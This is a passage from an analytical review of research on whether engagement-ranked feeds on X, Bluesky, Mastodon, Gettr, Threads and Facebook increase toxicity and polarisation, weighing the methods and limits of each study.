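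The subreddits also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues took equal numbers of posts from the three subreddits and two sets of Truth Social users, so each source would supply 20% of the posts on a topic if they were all alike. In a category of vulgar political insults, r/conservatives supplied 33% of the posts and r/Republican 30%, but r/Conservative supplied only 14%. All three use Reddit's ranking, so ranking is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that r/Conservative, the largest and most visible of the three, enforces civility more strictly. It also reserves some discussions for users who have shown that they are conservatives, so its members may differ too.

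### Bluesky's politeness and its politics

Bluesky is often the example people have in mind when they talk about a calmer platform. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) followed it from 9 January to 4 March 2024, four weeks on either side of its public opening. Only a small fraction of posts had worrying toxicity scores. The number of daily active users rose almost sixfold, to a million, the day after the opening, and toxicity didn't noticeably change. (Most of the newcomers soon lost interest, so this is a weak test of whether growth makes a platform ruder.)

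The data come from before May 2024, when Bluesky probably changed its default feed, so most of these users presumably read a chronological feed. That fits the view that engagement ranking causes hostility. But the users were also politically very similar. Among those who had shared at least five links to rated news sites, 75% leaned left and 7% leaned right.

Toxicity also varied within Bluesky. Nogara and colleagues identified the five largest communities of users who reposted each other. In the English-speaking political community, the median user's posts were 3.7% toxic, compared with 1.0% in an English-speaking community devoted to art and cartoons. A third English-speaking community, which shared more explicit art, reached 3.5%, so high scores weren't limited to the political community. The medians for the German and Japanese communities were zero, but those figures are unreliable because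 the classifier doesn't support either language. Japanese posts rose from 14% to 44% of the total after the opening, so the toxicity estimates don't cover a large part of Bluesky's conversation.

Nogara's team also didn't measure toxicity on X with the same classifier over the same weeks, so their low figures for Bluesky don't show how much calmer it was than X.

Quelle and Bovet found a similar political mix over a longer period. Judging by the news sites they linked to, 75% of users were left of centre and 5% were right of centre. Only 0.14% of all links led to sites with a record of fake news, conspiracy theories or propaganda. Engagement doesn't easily explain this low share, because in the study of seven platforms, which included Bluesky, a person's links to low-quality news drew slightly more engagement than their other links. The share was probably low because the people who joined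 Bluesky preferred outlets like the Guardian and the New York Times.

Custom feeds are unlikely to explain much of the calm either. Users had created 39,639 of them by May 2024, but only about 139,000 of the five million accounts, just under 3%, had ever liked one. More people must have used them, because people can read a feed without liking it. The most popular was the ranked feed now called Discover, so people who chose a feed were often choosing more ranking.

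Quelle and Bovet also applied Cinelli's measure to Bluesky. The platform looked like Reddit or Gab when they classified users by the news they shared, but more like Facebook or Twitter when they classified users by the side they took on the Israel–Palestine conflict. Because the software, the feeds and most of the period were the same, this casts doubt on any comparison that uses views on abortion for one platform and general politics for another, including Cinelli's own.

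### The same people on Twitter and Mastodon

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, researchers could compare how the same people posted on Twitter and Mastodon. In *Flocking to Mastodon*, Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023) searched tweets and profiles for Mastodon addresses and identified 136,009 Twitter users with Mastodon accounts. They collected these people's posts on both platforms from October and November 2022 and counted a post as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.5.

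On average, 4.02% of a person's tweets were toxic, compared with 2.07% of their Mastodon posts. Counting all the posts together gives 5.49% and 2.80%. These figures are higher because frequent posters tend to be ruder and carry more weight in the total. Either way, the rate on Mastodon was about half that on Twitter.

Twitter users who joined Mastodon wrote rude posts half as often there as on Twitter. Most kept tweeting as much as before, so the comparison is mostly between two accounts that one person was using at the same time. This is the best evidence here that Mastodon isn't calm just because calm people join it.

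People also used the two accounts for different things. Only 1.5% of the average user's Mastodon posts were identical to one of their tweets, and about 17% were similar. Popular hashtags on Twitter covered music, celebrities and politics, including calls for a general election. On Mastodon, people mostly discussed Mastodon and the move from Twitter.

A change of subject could produce the whole drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of Ann's political posts are toxic and 1% of her other posts are, wherever she writes them. If half of her tweets are about politics, 4.5% of her tweets are toxic:

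0.50 × 8% + 0.50 × 1% = 4.5%

If only 15% of her Mastodon posts are about politics, the figure there is about 2%:

0.15 × 8% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.05%

Ann is no politer about politics on Mastodon than on Twitter, but she talks about it less. Bin Zia and colleagues didn't compare posts on the same subject, so we can't tell from their figures how many migrants were like her. Ranking might still have caused part of the change in subject, if Twitter's feed showed people more politics and they responded to it.

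The typical migrant also had a smaller audience on Mastodon, with 38 followers compared with 744 on Twitter. Migrants' Mastodon accounts were typically about five weeks old, while their Twitter accounts were more than 11 years old. Many people behave better when they are new somewhere, and it is harder to get into feuds when they have so few followers.

#### What migrants wrote about, and who stayed

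Jeong, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon*, followed 10,011 users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon for ten weeks from late October 2022. On Twitter, those who drew the most likes and retweets often used hashtags about public issues, such as Covid and Ukraine, while the less popular ones wrote more about technology. On Mastodon, popular and unpopular users alike posted about photography, games, cats and programming.

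This is roughly what we would expect if Twitter's ranking rewarded political posts. A large general audience could also produce this pattern, because more people care about a war than about Python. Jeong and colleagues think the platforms' designs encourage these differences, but acknowledge that they did no causal analysis.

In the same data, the words "Twitter" or "Elon Musk" appeared in 13.6% of the migrants' Mastodon posts and 6.1% of their tweets, and the migrants tended to be negative about Twitter and Musk. Complaints about Musk may be harsh without a classifier scoring them as toxic, so the migrants could have shared a good deal of resentment on Mastodon even if their posts there scored low for toxicity.

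Twitter remained busier than Mastodon. Jeong's team put the difference at about four times, but they scaled each person's activity to that of the busiest users on the same platform. The raw totals they collected are closer, at 1.6 million tweets and retweets and about a million Mastodon posts and boosts.

Many of the migrants had gone back by the end of the ten weeks, and only 56% were still using Mastodon after 20 December. Those who stayed had been more active there and had talked to people on a wider range of servers. Selection therefore continues after people join. A survey of Mastodon users a year later would mostly reach people who liked the platform, and Mastodon might look calm partly because others had left.

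### A similar drop on Gettr

If migrants wrote fewer toxic posts on Mastodon mainly because of its chronological feed, moving to a very different kind of platform shouldn't have a similar effect. Gettr is a right-wing imitation of Twitter that attracted many people banned from Twitter. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, studied 1,588 verified Gettr users who were also active on Twitter, using 12 million of their tweets and retweets from July 2021 to May 2022.

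These people were less toxic on Gettr too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median toxicity score of their posts was 0.04 on Gettr and 0.09 on Twitter. (These scores aren't comparable with the percentages from Mastodon.) Stricter moderation is an unlikely reason, since Gettr advertised itself as a free speech platform and the researchers describe such alternatives as weakly regulated. Gettr's users broadly belonged to the American far right, so a progressive user base doesn't explain the difference either.

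Mekacher and colleagues think the lack of opponents on Gettr may explain the difference. To test this, they looked at whom these users mentioned on Twitter and how. People usually retweet a post to endorse it, but often quote one to attack it. For each account that the group mentioned, the researchers therefore calculated a quote ratio:

quote ratio = users who quoted the account ÷ users who quoted or retweeted it

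If 80 people in the group quoted a politician and 20 others only retweeted her, the ratio would be 0.8. Democrats had much higher ratios than Republicans, and Nancy Pelosi had the highest of any account that more than 100 people in the group mentioned. Tweets that mentioned accounts with high ratios were more toxic than those that mentioned accounts with low ratios. On Gettr, these users had almost no such accounts to attack. Of the 132 Democratic politicians they mentioned on Twitter, only Tulsi Gabbard had a known Gettr account.

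The comparison of tweets is more persuasive than the comparison of platforms because it involves the same people on the same platform, so differences in moderation or design between Twitter and Gettr can't explain the result. The tweets' topics could still matter, since a tweet about Pelosi is probably about politics and a tweet that mentions nobody may not be.

Mekacher and colleagues don't describe how Gettr ordered posts, which limits what their result can show about ranking. If Gettr ranked posts for engagement, people became less toxic while still using an engagement-ranked feed. If its feed was chronological, they left the ranked feed and their opponents at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In either case, the tweets about Democrats support the idea that leaving opponents behind reduced toxicity, but they don't show by how much.

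Gettr as a whole was not especially polite. Its unverified users had a median score of 0.17, about four times that of the verified users who were also on Twitter. People who come from Twitter can therefore write more politely on a new platform than they did on Twitter, even if the new platform's users are rude overall.

This matters for Mastodon and Bluesky because they also have few conservatives for left-leaning users to quarrel with. Ranking could still be partly responsible, though. The less hostile feed that Milli's team built worked mainly by removing opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side, and a ranked feed may show people opponents they would otherwise not have seen. If ranking and the presence of opponents work together, we could learn little about how much each contributes from a move to a platform that has neither.

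### More toxicity on Mastodon than on Threads

*FediverseSharing* (Jeong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found higher average toxicity among Mastodon users, whose home feed is chronological, than among Threads users, whose feed is ranked. If engagement ranking drives hostility, we would expect more of it on Threads. The study covered more than 20,000 Threads users who had chosen to share their posts with Mastodon, and a similar number of Mastodon users who had interacted with them. It averaged toxicity over each person's posts. Both groups had a mean below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores varied more widely on Mastodon.

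The researchers credit Threads' professional moderation, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The way they found people may also have contributed. The Mastodon users were in the sample because they had replied to someone on Threads, and people who reply to strangers on a platform owned by Meta may well be more argumentative than the average Mastodon user. The Threads users had opted into sharing, some of them perhaps to reach a larger audience, which would give them a reason to be pleasant. Language could matter too, because toxicity classifiers don't treat all languages alike, and English was the main language in over 90% of the Mastodon users' profiles and about 75% of the Threads users'.

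Even with these problems, the result is a reason not to judge ranking by a single pair of platforms. X looks worse than Mastodon, but Threads, which also has a ranked feed, looks better. The feeds of X and Threads may well reward different things, but the platforms also differ in their moderation and users.

### Which explanations survive

The table sets out what each comparison rules out as a complete explanation of its own result, and what remains.

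| Comparison | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, Mastodon and Truth Social in one month | People were discussing different events | One-sided membership, moderation, ranking |
| Three conservative subreddits | Different ranking software | Moderation, differences between members |
| The same people on Twitter and Mastodon | Only calm people join Mastodon | Subject, audience, moderation, missing opponents, ranking |
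| The same people on Twitter and Gettr | Only calm people join Gettr | Missing opponents, subject, audience, possibly ranking |
| Threads and Mastodon | A ranked feed always makes a platform ruder than a chronological one | Moderation, language, how researchers found the users |

The studies of users who moved between platforms show that the same person behaves differently on different platforms, so users' temperament can't fully explain why some platforms are calmer. Who else is on the platform seems to matter a great deal, and on Gettr it may have mattered more than anything the software did. Engagement ranking isn't needed to explain any of these comparisons, but only the comparison of subreddits makes it an unlikely explanation.

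All of them concern what people wrote, whom they replied to or which links they shared. None of the researchers asked users how they felt about the other party. Someone who writes half as many toxic posts after moving to Mastodon may have come to dislike Republicans less, or may have nobody there to argue with.

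## What happened when engagement ranking was added to Bluesky

Someone who moves from Twitter to Mastodon gets a new feed, a new audience and new moderators at once, so studies of migrants can't tell which of these made people calmer. On Bluesky, researchers can change only the feed, because anyone can write a custom one. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server that the feed's creator runs. The server returns a ranked list of posts, which Bluesky displays. Bluesky sets no limits on what the list contains.

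Researchers can therefore build several feeds that draw on the same pool of posts and randomly assign people to different feeds. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in their feeds.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, run around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky, gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks, and collected about 20 million posts. Participants joined in waves, so they spent five or six weeks in the trial before the election and two or three after it. They agreed to keep the assigned feed as their default, log in twice a day, post or react at least three times a week, and answer a survey every Sunday.

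### How the three feeds worked

All three feeds started from Bluesky's public stream of new posts. The researchers removed spam, bots, hate speech, sexual content and anything not in English, so even the engagement-based feed was milder than it would have been unfiltered.

The **reverse-chronological feed** put the newest posts first. Unlike Bluesky's own Following feed, it sampled posts from all over the platform. Its mix of content closely matched the platform's average.

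The **engagement-based feed** started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky in the past day and the past week. Software turned the text of each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar posts got similar numbers. It then picked the popular posts whose embeddings were closest to those of posts the participant had liked. The description includes nothing like the heavy weight X gives to replies.

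The **"diversified extremity" feed** used the same method to find candidates, then rescored the political ones:

score = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (1 if the author is a superposter, otherwise 0)

P is a classifier's estimated probability. A superposter is someone who posts more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the top 1% of users. The weights penalised toxic posts and superposters, and rewarded constructive posts.

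In a pilot, this adjustment was small. It multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for the most toxic posts, and 1.02, for the most constructive. At 1,000 likes, the most toxic posts would therefore rank level with a post that had a neutral multiplier of 1 and about 785 likes, and the most constructive with one that had about 1,150.

The pilot used posts from one week in May 2024. About 2.9% of all posts were toxic, compared with 4.3% of the top 250 posts by engagement and 2.8% of the top 250 after rescoring. The two simulated feeds therefore differed by about four toxic posts.

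In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team wasn't making any "top-down decision about content itself" and was only reducing the influence of extreme users. This doesn't quite fit the formula, because penalising toxic political posts is a decision about content. Only the penalty for superposters applies regardless of what people write.

### What people saw

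Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that these rose by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight gives a smaller rise for political posts after the election, 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% may refer mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57% rise would make a little under 40% of the engagement-based feed political.

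These ratios are larger than the 1.14 for political posts in the audit of X with AI agents, but the baselines differ. The baseline on X was a feed of accounts that the artificial users had chosen to follow, while on Bluesky it was a sample of the whole platform, including many posts of art and cats. Committed partisans probably follow more political accounts than the average user does, so the Bluesky ratios would probably have been smaller if the baseline had been their own Following feeds.

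About 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic. Engagement ranking raised that share too, and by more after the election than before. Brady and colleagues traced much of the increase to posts from accounts that participants didn't follow. In the worst week, 15.8% of those posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts they did follow. This suggests that promoting what is popular across the platform spreads more toxicity than promoting what is popular among a person's contacts. It also suggests that Bluesky's Discover feed, which shows posts by strangers, carries more of this risk than the Following feed.

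Bluesky grew quickly during the trial, with daily posts, likes and follows increasing more than tenfold between August and December 2024. In a sample of 2,862 users, those who joined after 1 September expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier users (an average classifier score of 0.27 compared with 0.24) but were no more toxic. All three groups in the trial were exposed to the same influx of new users, so it can't by itself explain the differences between the feeds. But it gave the engagement ranking more outrage to promote, which may be one reason the gap widened after the election.

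The diversified extremity feed had less toxic, political and outraged content than the engagement-based feed, as the researchers intended. It also had slightly less constructive content, even though its formula rewarded it. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed outrage, typically in an angry sentence at the end of a reasoned argument, and engagement ranking favoured these posts. On average, superposters wrote both more constructively and more toxically than other people, so penalising them removed some of both kinds of content. Feeds like MySky that reward constructive posts could have the same problem.

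### What people thought others felt and accepted

Every week, participants rated how they thought their own party felt about the other one, from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly like). Participants with the engagement-based feed gave lower ratings than those with the chronological feed, particularly after the election. Bluesky leans left, so most of the political hostility in the feed presumably came from the left. A Democrat who saw more of it would have had some reason to think that Democrats were angry, though the feed made angry Democrats seem more common than they were.

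Participants also estimated how much of Bluesky was political, how much was toxic, and how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. The researchers compared the first two estimates with their classifiers' results, and the third with the average of participants' own views on whether such posts were acceptable. The table shows the average error before the election, adjusted for how often people logged in. A positive number means people guessed too high.

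| Feed | Share of posts that are political | Share of posts that are toxic | How acceptable others find toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-chronological | +36.6 | +32.8 | +2.1 |
| Engagement-based | +33.4 | +29.0 | −3.2 |
| Diversified extremity | +33.3 | +30.5 | +0.3 |

(The first two columns are in percentage points, and the third is in points on a scale from −50 to 50.)

All three groups greatly overestimated how political and how toxic Bluesky was. People with the engagement-based feed gave estimates 3 to 4 points lower than people with the chronological feed. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because the engagement-based feed contained more political and toxic content. The difference between the two groups faded after the election.

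This looks like a small gain in accuracy by the supplement's own definition of the measure, although the supplement describes it as a loss. The estimates started too high, and the engagement-based feed lowered them slightly.

The other surprising result, in the third column, was that people with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts but thought other users tolerated them less than those users really did. This is Kellogg Insight's account, and the figures in the supplement match it. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the reverse, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. People with the engagement-based feed also found toxic posts less acceptable themselves. On both questions, their answers were 4 to 5 points lower than those of people with the chronological feed, before and after the election.

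Brady suspects that people who see toxic posts also see the fights that follow, and conclude that their network disapproves. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The result doesn't fit the simple idea that seeing more abuse makes people think abuse is normal. The chronological group's error was also small, at about 2 points in the other direction, so the engagement-based feed did little harm to accuracy on this question. People with the diversified extremity feed were almost exactly right on average, although the difference between them and the chronological group could easily be due to chance.

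### What people did and how they felt

The feeds made no significant difference to how often people liked, shared or wrote political, moral, emotional or toxic posts, although the data can rule out only very large changes. Hardly anyone in the trial engaged with this content, and a small minority accounted for most of the engagement.

Epstein and colleagues proposed that ranking on X comes to favour outrage through a "flywheel" that depends on a person's own angry replies. On Bluesky, participants who rarely interacted with such posts still got more of them, because the posts were popular with other people. This is closer to the loop that D'Ignazi and colleagues modelled, in which extreme readers' likes influence what others see.

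People logged in about equally often with each feed, which Brady and colleagues take as a sign that a platform can reduce toxic content without losing activity. But the participants had agreed to log in twice a day, so their logins are weak evidence of whether people would gradually leave a calmer feed if they were free to. The survey answers on enjoyment are more useful. After the election, people with the diversified extremity feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did.

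The most important outcome for polarisation is people's own hostility towards the other party, and the researchers had planned to make it a main outcome of the trial. When *Nature* reviewed their plan before the trial began, two referees warned that the sample was probably too small to detect an effect on hostility. The researchers then made it an exploratory outcome and concentrated on what people thought others felt.

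In the published referee reports, one referee, who read the results before publication, summarised them as showing that the chronological feed reduced both users' own animosity and the animosity they perceived in others. Northwestern University's announcement mentions only perceived animosity. If the finding is right, it links the ranking of a real feed to how people feel about their opponents, which comparisons between platforms have not been able to test. But small trials like this one tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so it needs repeating with more people.

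The trial also didn't measure affective polarisation in the usual sense, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the opposing one. Participants rated only the opposing party on a feeling thermometer. Nine other questions, such as whether they hated the other side or thought it evil, also measured only dislike of that side.

### What the referees doubted

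Referees reviewed the plan for this study before it was run, when it could still be changed. The original plan was to recruit people who had never used Bluesky and give them anonymous accounts. One referee objected that these people would have no friends on the platform and no reputation to protect, so researchers could learn little about ordinary social media from their behaviour. Another pointed out that participants could log in twice, like the first post they saw and leave. The researchers decided to recruit existing users instead, which addressed the first objection and part of the second.

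#### Resemblance to a commercial feed

A referee asked whether the engagement-based feed was meant to imitate the feeds of large platforms or simply to maximise engagement. Brady and colleagues replied that they mainly wanted to maximise engagement, although they had designed the feed with Twitter's published code in mind. Their feed is much cruder than X's current system, which predicts fifteen separate reactions. The trial is therefore limited as evidence about X, but it also shows that a feed can amplify outrage by ranking posts on popularity and similarity to past likes, without giving replies special weight.

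The same referee suggested a fourth group that would keep using Bluesky as usual. The team declined because they weren't sure they could recruit enough people. The trial therefore doesn't show how any of the three feeds compares with Discover or Following, the feeds that Bluesky's users actually get.

#### Results that follow from the design

Another referee thought that measuring the feeds' content did little more than check that the software worked. This is a fair point about the diversified extremity feed, since a formula that penalises toxic political posts should produce fewer of them. It is less persuasive for the engagement-based feed, because nobody had programmed that feed to select outrage. The researchers also noted that a post can be moral and emotional without being toxic, such as a call to join a protest or an ashamed apology, so penalising toxicity need not reduce all moral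 and emotional content.

The referee also objected to the third feed's original name, "representative diversification", because a representative feed could simply show a random selection of posts. The researchers accepted this and renamed the feed.

#### Compliance and dropout

Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed at least once and 1,475 completed the trial. Among those who opened their feed, dropout was 21.8% with the chronological feed, 19.7% with the engagement-based feed and 17.2% with the diversified extremity feed. These differences could be due to chance, but a referee noted that they fit earlier findings that people spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. If the people who found the chronological feed dull were also the least political, their departure could distort the comparison. The researchers reran the analyses with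 looser and stricter rules about whom to include and reached the same conclusions.

They also filled in missing survey answers with the average for the person's group. They had announced this in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. But using averages makes people in each group look more alike than they were, which tends to make differences between groups look more certain.

#### One platform and two months

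In its announcement, the university acknowledges that Bluesky leans left and that two months is a short time. Bluesky's left lean affected the design. The original plan reserved at least a quarter of the third feed for posts from the other side. The team dropped this rule after a referee questioned it, and argued that the new version would also work on a platform with few opponents to show. On a more politically mixed platform, engagement ranking might show people more insults from opponents and could affect their feelings quite differently.

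Critics of engagement ranking are mostly concerned with its effects over years, but participants had their feeds for at most three weeks after the election, when the differences in content were largest.

### Open platforms as laboratories

Condom-Tibau and colleagues call trials of this kind open platform field experiments. In a September 2026 framework, they define these as studies in which independent researchers change a working part of a live platform, such as the app, the ranking or a moderation service. They distinguish openness from decentralisation. The experiments depend on outsiders being able to alter the platform, and a platform can spread control among many operators without letting outsiders alter its ranking.

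The alternatives to a custom feed all have drawbacks. In a laboratory, researchers can control everything people see, but people may react differently to a mock-up than to their own feed. Simulations are easy to scale, but they depend on assumptions that often can't be tested. Browser extensions work on real platforms such as X, but they usually only rearrange posts the platform has already selected. Greenwood and Garg point out that this makes it easier to demote a type of post than to show more of it. A custom feed can choose from every public post.

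Greenwood and Garg built a feed, Paper Skygest, to show that researchers can keep one running without paying anyone to use it. It shows posts about academic papers from accounts the reader follows, newest first. From March to September 2025 it averaged 1,029 users a day, all of whom had found it for themselves. About half of the people who tried it more than a few times had stopped using it after the first week, but most of the rest were still using it nearly as often four months later.

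Readers of the Paper Skygest feed were about four times as likely to like a post at the top as one that never got higher than fifth place. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the top article drew only about twice as many clicks as the one in tenth place, so order may matter more in a real feed than in a list of news articles. The comparison is rough, because the top posts on Paper Skygest were also the newest, and people may prefer new posts.

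Greenwood and Garg propose using feeds like theirs for randomised trials. Participants would use the feed because they liked it, rather than because they had promised researchers to log in twice a day, so their decision to stay or leave would reflect what they thought of it. But people who seek out a feed of research papers are unusual, and a trial of political ranking would need a feed that attracts people with a wider range of interests. Condom-Tibau and colleagues also mention tools that let people design a personal feed or help them explain what they want from one. Researchers could use these to test alternatives to engagement ranking that users choose themselves.

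#### What these trials can't change

About 1,800 people used the experimental feeds in the trial by Brady and colleagues. The feeds changed what those people saw, but had too few users to give anyone on Bluesky a reason to write angrier posts. The trial would therefore have missed any platform-wide increase in angry posts caused by engagement ranking.

The reactions that made posts popular also came mostly from people outside the trial, who were reading other feeds. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving engagement ranking to a few people on an otherwise unchanged Bluesky.

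Researchers also can't choose who joins Bluesky. They could design a feed that gives half its space to conservatives, but they would struggle to find enough conservative posts to fill it. They could give participants stricter or looser moderation, but the people writing the posts would still be subject to Bluesky's usual rules. To find out how people write when everyone around them has a ranked feed, researchers would have to persuade whole communities to adopt one or wait for a platform to change its ranking for everybody.

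## Whether switching ranking off undoes its effects

The Bluesky trial gave some people an engagement-ranked feed for eight weeks. Someone who leaves X for Mastodon makes the opposite change, often after years of reading a ranked feed. If those years made them colder towards the other party, switching to an unranked feed may not undo that.

Comparisons between platforms would then understate the effect of ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that years of engagement ranking have widened the feeling thermometer gap by 6 points for everyone on X, and that 2 of those points fade in the first year after someone leaves. A researcher who compares people a year after they moved to Mastodon with otherwise identical people who stayed on X will find a difference of 2 points, a third of the real effect. If nothing fades, the researcher will find no difference and may conclude that ranking is harmless.

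Researchers have tested for such lasting effects by switching ranking off for randomly chosen existing users of Facebook, Instagram and X.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that academics ran on Facebook and Instagram with Meta, which owns both, around the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months from 24 September, some of them had a reverse-chronological feed and the others kept the ranked one. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarisation (Tech Policy Press, *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*).

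The table shows how the feeds differed, using figures from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The changes are relative, so +15% means the share grew by 15%, not by 15 percentage points.

| Type of content | Average share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
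|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed was more political and less rude, with more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Uncivil posts were rare to begin with, so the fall was small in absolute terms. If the ranked feed had 3.2 uncivil posts per 100, the chronological feed had about 1.8. People with the chronological feed also spent roughly a fifth less time on the platforms.

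Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. Two related trials on Facebook also had no measurable effect on affective polarisation. In one, researchers removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half, and in the other they reduced posts from politically like-minded sources.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't moved. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for a long time. If the third explanation is right, the platforms could have had lasting effects that a new feed can't quickly undo.

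#### Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's usual ranked feed did not stay in place throughout the three-month trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between the election and early March.

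As a rough calculation, suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole trial and didn't affect the chronological feed. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed, there were about 169 in the chronological one. Without the measures, the ranked feed would have had 100 ÷ 0.76, or about 132. The chronological feed would then have had 28% more than the ranked feed, instead of 69% more. The real correction is probably smaller, because the election came almost six weeks into the trial. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

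Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The editors of *Science*, which published the trial, later wrote that the emergency measures might have influenced its conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Outsiders can't determine how much they did, because Meta hasn't published the timing and effects of most of the changes.

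The criticism is stronger for misinformation than for polarisation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that, in another experiment during the same election, cutting people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effects on attitudes. A temporary 24% cut in such content is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect on feelings. The measures may also have made the ranked feed less hostile in other ways, but it was still ruder than the chronological feed.

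### Switching ranking on and off on X

Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as off, because some participants in their trial were already using X's chronological feed in July 2023. Of those who completed the trial, 580 had switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and 626 had stayed on the chronological feed. Among people used to the ranked feed, 1,841 had switched to the chronological one and 1,918 had stayed.

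| After about seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who stayed on the chronological feed stand out. The other three groups had all spent time on the ranked feed, and their answers were similar whether or not they were still using it. (The first two columns are a fair comparison with each other, as are the last two. Comparing across the halves is riskier, because participants had chosen their original feeds.)

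Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Turning ranking on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning ranking off moved it 0.02 SD in the same direction, which could easily be chance. Judging by the reported P value, the interval for switching off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal (−0.12).

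Affective polarisation didn't change in either experiment. The researchers combined it with partisanship in a single index, which moved by less than 0.01 SD both times. They describe these null results as precise, but partisanship rarely changes in seven weeks, so that half of the index may account for some of the precision.

A shift to the right isn't necessarily polarisation, because the parties would be as far apart as before if everyone moved by the same amount. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If that is right, Republicans and Democrats moved slightly further apart on policy without liking each other any less.

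#### The accounts people kept following

The ranked feed showed people about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, while people who left it kept following the accounts they already followed.

These follows also changed people's chronological feeds. At the end of the trial, the researchers looked at what participants saw, or would have seen, in chronological order. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. The estimate is rough (the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 participants supplied their feeds at that stage, but it is direct evidence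 that a chronological feed can reflect the effects of earlier ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching ranking off had no effect. Someone who found an activist through the ranked feed in 2021 would still have seen that activist's posts in a chronological feed in 2023.

Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on these traits. They couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might influence both the choice of feed and the response to a new one. Imperfect compliance is a less likely explanation, because lapses would have weakened both effects.

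Nobody in this trial switched ranking on and then off again, which would have directly tested whether its effects persist. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says the effect could grow or fade over a longer period.

#### What persistence can explain

Persistence could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political opinions. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of change in affective polarisation. If the accounts people followed while ranking was on hide the effect of switching it off, affective polarisation should still change when people switch ranking on, and on X it didn't.

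Defenders of the view that ranking polarises people can still reply that participants who began on the chronological feed may have used the ranked one in earlier years, so some of the effect could already have been there. They can also reply that seven weeks may be too short. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Both replies are plausible, but neither is evidence that an effect exists.

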